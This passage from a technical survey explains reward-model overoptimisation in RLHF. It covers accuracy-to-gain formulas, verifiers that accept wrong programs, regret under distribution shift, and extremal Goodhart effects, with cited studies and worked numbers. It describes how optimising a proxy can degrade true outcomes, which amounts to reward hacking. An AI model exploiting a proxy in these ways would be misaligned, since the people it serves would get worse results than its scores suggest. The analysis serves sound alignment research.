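Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, but a developer who can wait for each result may do better. Suppose the labels are exact and every answer suits every question. By comparing each winner with a new answer, the developer can find the best of 300,001 answers with 300,000 comparisons. That answer is worth about 4.6σ more than average. Comparing every pair among 774 answers takes about as many labels, but the best of them is worth only 3.17σ more than average.

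Fresh comparisons also help a trained reward model by covering the answers that optimisation produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised a policy against it.

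The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. At KL divergences above about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the scores of fourth-round policies that had restarted from the original model stayed positive. Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it four times as much data. Using only the latest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still produced a large improvement, so fresher data must have helped.

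Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better proxy.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the researchers chose to compare the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model's final layers disagreed most. When the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative, for example, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model almost nothing, and comparing "positive" with "Neutral." would be more useful.

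With a 9-billion-parameter policy, this method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of conventional training on 200,000 comparisons from the original policy. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. They also used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of people, both to rate the pairs and to judge the results. Choosing the most informative pairs could work less well with people if those pairs are also the hardest to judge.

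## Whether a more accurate proxy leads to better choices

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. More capacity and data generally raise this accuracy. But a developer who selects one answer from thousands, or trains a policy against the scores, needs to know how good the resulting answers are.

### From accuracy to gain

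In the Gaussian model, accuracy settles the matter. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy U and the true goal V, and compare two random candidates. Measured in standard deviations, the difference in their true values is a standard normal variable A. The difference in their scores is ρA + √(1 − ρ²)·B, where B is another standard normal variable, independent of A. The point (A, B) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences have opposite signs only if that direction falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. Pairwise accuracy is therefore

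1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The best of n candidates is worth m on average, and the one with the highest proxy score is worth m·ρ on average, so ρ is also the share of the attainable gain that best-of-n achieves. For each level of accuracy, the table lists this share and both losses for a choice among 1,000 candidates, assuming that the error is independent noise.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of attainable gain | Regret | Disappointment |
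|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 2.24 | 9.48 |
| 75% | 71% | 0.95 | 2.29 |
| 85% | 89% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 97% | 99.6% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A proxy that misranks one pair in four still achieves most of the gain, because most of its mistakes are between candidates of similar value. At high accuracy, the share of the gain lost is about 4.9 times the square of the error rate, so halving the error rate cuts the loss to a quarter.

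Here, selecting by the proxy captures a share ρ of the possible gain, however many candidates there are. A rise in accuracy from 85% to 87.8% is enough to keep absolute regret constant as the number of candidates grows from 1,000 to a million. More capable policies could also add selection pressure, but Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores for both policy sizes they tried.

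The formula requires the model's accuracy at ranking true values, which a test against human votes does not measure directly. Suppose votes match the true order 80% of the time and their errors are random. A reward model with a true accuracy of 85% would then agree with only 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of the votes. The largest Qwen3 model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* agreed with 70.6% of Chatbot Arena choices. If that were its true accuracy, it would achieve 60% of the attainable gain, but if the votes were as noisy as in this example, it would achieve nearly 90%. Shared biases have the opposite effect, since a model that copies the voters' mistakes agrees with more votes than its true accuracy warrants.

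The formula also depends on normality. The earlier proxy with heavy-tailed Student error ranks about 95% of pairs correctly, so the formula would predict 99% of the gain. But the candidate it scores highest out of a million has a true value of only about 0.4, compared with 4.86 for the best candidate.

### The formula and trained reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived a similar relationship, assuming that all error is regressional and normal. They related accuracy to the winner's true value divided by its score, a ratio that equals ρ² under these assumptions. At 75% accuracy, the winner's true value is therefore half its score. They wrote accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but the integral reduces to the arcsine formula.

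Their ratio measures disappointment, and accuracy determines disappointment only for this type of error. The reward model that scored clarity but not correctness also ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but its winner's true value equals its score on average.

To compare the theory with practice, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised a policy against each model, using either best-of-n with 1,280 answers or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model itself.

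More accurate proxies generally achieved a larger share of the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to different results, and some were far from the theoretical curve. Gold scores hardly dropped under heavy best-of-n selection when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, as expected from regressional error, but they declined noticeably for nearly all proxies when 15% of the labels were flipped. Wen and colleagues suspect that other Goodhart effects caused this decline.

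The most informative test pairs depended on how hard the method optimised. Accuracy predicted the outcome best on pairs of middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and on pairs of top and middling answers for PPO, which moved the policy further. Average accuracy over all pairs can therefore hide mistakes among the answers that a strongly optimised policy will produce.

Wen and colleagues also measured calibration, which compares the model's confidence in each pair with how often it is right. Calibration barely predicted the gain, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is unsurprising, since rescaling the scores changes their calibration but not which answer scores highest.

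In a separate test, they compared reward models trained from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy tracked the best-of-n results much more closely across these models than across models of one size trained on different amounts of data. They suggest that the same-size models may have been too similar in accuracy to tell apart.

### Pass-or-fail scores

Some proxies only accept or reject an answer, as when a program runs unit tests on code. Researchers call such a proxy a *verifier*. A developer can generate answers until one passes, but an incorrect answer may pass too. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then an accepted answer is correct with probability

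p / (p + f(1 − p)).

More attempts make it likelier that some answer passes, but they don't change the probability that a passing answer is correct. If 10% of wrong answers pass (f = 0.1), a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 94% accuracy with unlimited attempts. A model that is right 10% of the time reaches only 53%, which is below the stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt. Reducing f to 0.01 would raise the weaker model's maximum to 92%.

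In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original unit tests in two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, then used much more extensive tests to check which programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, and several models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

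They then applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts because models solved the easy tasks early and kept trying on the hard ones.

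In an invented example, half the tasks are easy (p = 0.8), half are hard (p = 0.01), and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. A correct submission earns 1, and a task where no answer passes the verifier earns 0.

| Maximum attempts | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Net benefit, cost 1 | Net benefit, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.0% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 5.4% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
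| 10 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| Unlimited | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0.16 | −1.11 |

The error in this example is regressional, because nobody games the tests and a pass is equally strong evidence on every attempt at a given task. The net benefit falls because extra attempts add submissions on hard tasks, where a pass is weak evidence. A developer who could recognise the hard tasks would submit nothing on them.

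*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds how much a verifier's false positives can lower the success rate. With N candidates, the loss is at most N times the average false positive rate, compared with an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point with 10 candidates, but with 1,000 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. To keep the same guarantee with ten times as many candidates, a developer needs a verifier with a tenth of the false positive rate, a much faster improvement than the Gaussian model requires.

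A better verifier helps if nothing else changes. *T1* (2025) proves that, for a generator that is right half the time, best-of-n with n of at least 2 succeeds more often if the verifier recognises more of the wrong answers. But one verifier can catch more wrong answers than another while also rejecting more correct ones, and overall accuracy is then a poor guide to which is better for selection.

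A less accurate verifier can lead to much better choices if the model has enough attempts. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct. A lenient verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so it is 90% accurate on a balanced test. A strict verifier accepts 20% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, so it is only 60% accurate on the same test. But 96% of the answers the strict verifier accepts are correct, compared with 50% for the lenient one. The model needs about 48 attempts on average to produce an answer that the strict verifier accepts, and about six for the lenient one.

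According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), Dorner and colleagues (2025) describe how this trade-off between accuracy and computation depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which relates the share of correct answers accepted to the share of wrong answers accepted. In the example, the ratio of the first share to the second is 200 for the strict verifier and 9 for the lenient one. This ratio and p determine the ceiling, while the number of attempts depends on how often the verifier accepts any answer.

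### Low average error and high regret

So far, the candidates have come from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so answers that were almost absent when the developer measured the proxy's error can become common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret.

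The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the average absolute error on the data distribution, and suppose every answer has probability at least q under that distribution. If the policy always gives the answer with the highest score, its regret is at most the error on that answer minus the error on the best one. Each error contributes at least q times its size to ε, so regret is at most ε/q. With ten equally common answers and an average error of 0.001, regret is at most 0.01.

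The guarantee weakens as the rarest answer gets rarer. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1. For any ε above zero, let the worst answer have a probability slightly below ε, and let the reward model score it just above 1 while scoring every other answer perfectly. The average error is then no more than ε, but regret is as large as it can be because the worst answer gets the highest score. More data may correct this mistake, but the same average error would allow an equally bad mistake on a different rare answer. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, most of them extremely improbable, so ε/q is useless as a practical bound.

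Limiting the KL divergence helps less than one might expect. If the overrated answer has a probability of one in a million, a policy can give it half the time at a KL divergence of about 6.2. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence with about 1,340 candidates, which would include the overrated answer only about 0.13% of the time. The bounds on disappointment and regret derived earlier for best-of-n limit the effect of such rare errors because the candidates come from the distribution on which the developer measured the error. Reinforcement learning fails here because the policy leaves that distribution, so the failure is extremal and not regressional.

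### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a proxy used in reinforcement learning can also rank every answer correctly and still lead to a poor policy. They explain this by *reward variance*, which is how much the scores differ among answers the current policy is likely to give.

Suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each answer, which sets that answer's probability. Without a KL penalty, the training signal for an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. For two equally likely answers that score 0.9 and 0.1, the signal for the better one is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the signal is 0.005. The ranking is the same, but the policy initially learns 40 times more slowly in the second case.

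Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training takes arbitrarily long with some perfectly accurate reward models, while an almost completely inaccurate one can bring a quick improvement by giving one good answer a very high score.

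In their main experiment, a larger reward model provided the true scores, and they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several proxies. The proxies differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own answers and how many came from an existing dataset. The researchers normalised the scores so that their variances were comparable.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
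|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed true scores ranked every pair correctly, but training on them raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one proxy even worked better than the true scores. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward functions, one of which the researchers had deliberately compressed.

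The advantage of the inaccurate proxies is temporary, because with enough training the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may decline. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true reward with less KL divergence. Razin and colleagues therefore describe a failure of optimisation speed that involves no Goodhart effect. This failure doesn't affect best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

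Their table shows a separate problem with relying on benchmarks. The proxy trained without the policy's answers is the most accurate of the three on the existing dataset but the least accurate on the answers the policy actually gives. For best-of-n, the arcsine formula would convert these two accuracies into 73% and 27% of the attainable gain, respectively.

### When further optimisation does harm

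In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied proxies with a fixed error and no random noise. They used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew two random reward functions, used one as the true goal, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not indicate how often a trained reward model would cause the same problem.

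Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then continues along it. If the angle between the proxy and the true goal is less than 90 degrees, the true reward almost always rises at first. But the direction along the face can be at a different angle to the true goal, and the true reward may then fall.

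In a two-dimensional version, suppose a policy can raise the correctness of its answers by up to 1 unit and their length by up to 3. The true goal is twice the correctness minus the length, but the proxy is correctness plus length. Optimisation first raises both equally until correctness reaches its limit, and the true goal rises from 0 to 1. After that, only length can increase, and the true goal falls to −1 as length reaches 3.

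Now suppose a more accurate proxy gives length a weight of only 0.01. The true goal peaks at 1.99, close to the maximum of 2, but still falls to −1 under full optimisation. This end point changes only when the weight on length becomes negative, which happens when the angle between the proxy and the true goal drops below about 27 degrees. While the angle is larger than that, a more accurate proxy raises the peak but does not make it safe to keep optimising indefinitely. Once the angle is smaller, the harm disappears, even though the proxy is still inexact.

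This failure is extremal Goodhart, because once the policy has made the changes that improve both the proxy and the goal, it moves on to changes that raise the proxy but lower the goal. Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this drop.

### When there are too many outcomes to describe

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy needs to be safe when an agent can choose among a vast number of outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the agent could have reached without any information about its environment or the true goal. For example, a robot with an untrained controller would probably just fall over, while a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

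In their main theorem, the true values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and they don't depend on which outcomes the agent can bring about. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables, one with the threshold as its probability of "yes" and the other with roughly the value that results from optimising an unrelated goal.

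D is divided by p because a proxy that identifies one safe outcome is useless if the agent cannot reach it, so the proxy must identify enough safe outcomes for at least one to be reachable. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the unrelated goal, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so a developer relying only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues imagine millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to specify.

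A larger reward model cannot avoid this requirement, because capacity does not add information about what people want. Correcting the scores would not help either, because the proof begins with proxies whose scores are already posterior means given the proxy's information. The expected disappointment is therefore zero, and the loss is regret. This loss resembles regressional Goodhart in that the proxy estimates each outcome's value imprecisely. But the result is worse than doing nothing useful because optimisation moves away from the familiar outcomes that ordinary behaviour produces, which is extremal Goodhart.

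A Bayesian agent with the correct prior could avoid the catastrophe by treating the proxy as evidence about the true goal. It could always choose the best uninformed policy, so its expected result would be at least as good as that policy's. The agent in the theorem instead treats the proxy as the goal itself and ignores the evidence that ordinary behaviour is usually safe.

The weakest point of Marklund and colleagues' theorem, as in the model that Aouad and colleagues use, is the assumption of independent values, which rules out generalisation. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, where p is the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p may stay tiny, assuming that all outcomes in a group are reachable in exactly the same environments.

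That assumption is doubtful for the software agent. Two records of a successful update that differ only in their time stamps have the same value, but the agent can produce each of them only at a particular time. Any one record is therefore very unlikely to be reachable, even though some successful update may almost always be. If so, p is close to 1 for successful updates as a group, and the bound falls from millions of bits to about two. The information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on how well a reward model can recognise outcomes that differ only in unimportant ways, and greater capacity may help with that.

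Marklund and colleagues base their conclusion about limiting capabilities on a separate theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any information limit, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of selection pressure that together give a better result than the best uninformed policy. The theorem assumes that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. It does not include a method for developers to find the right level of pressure.
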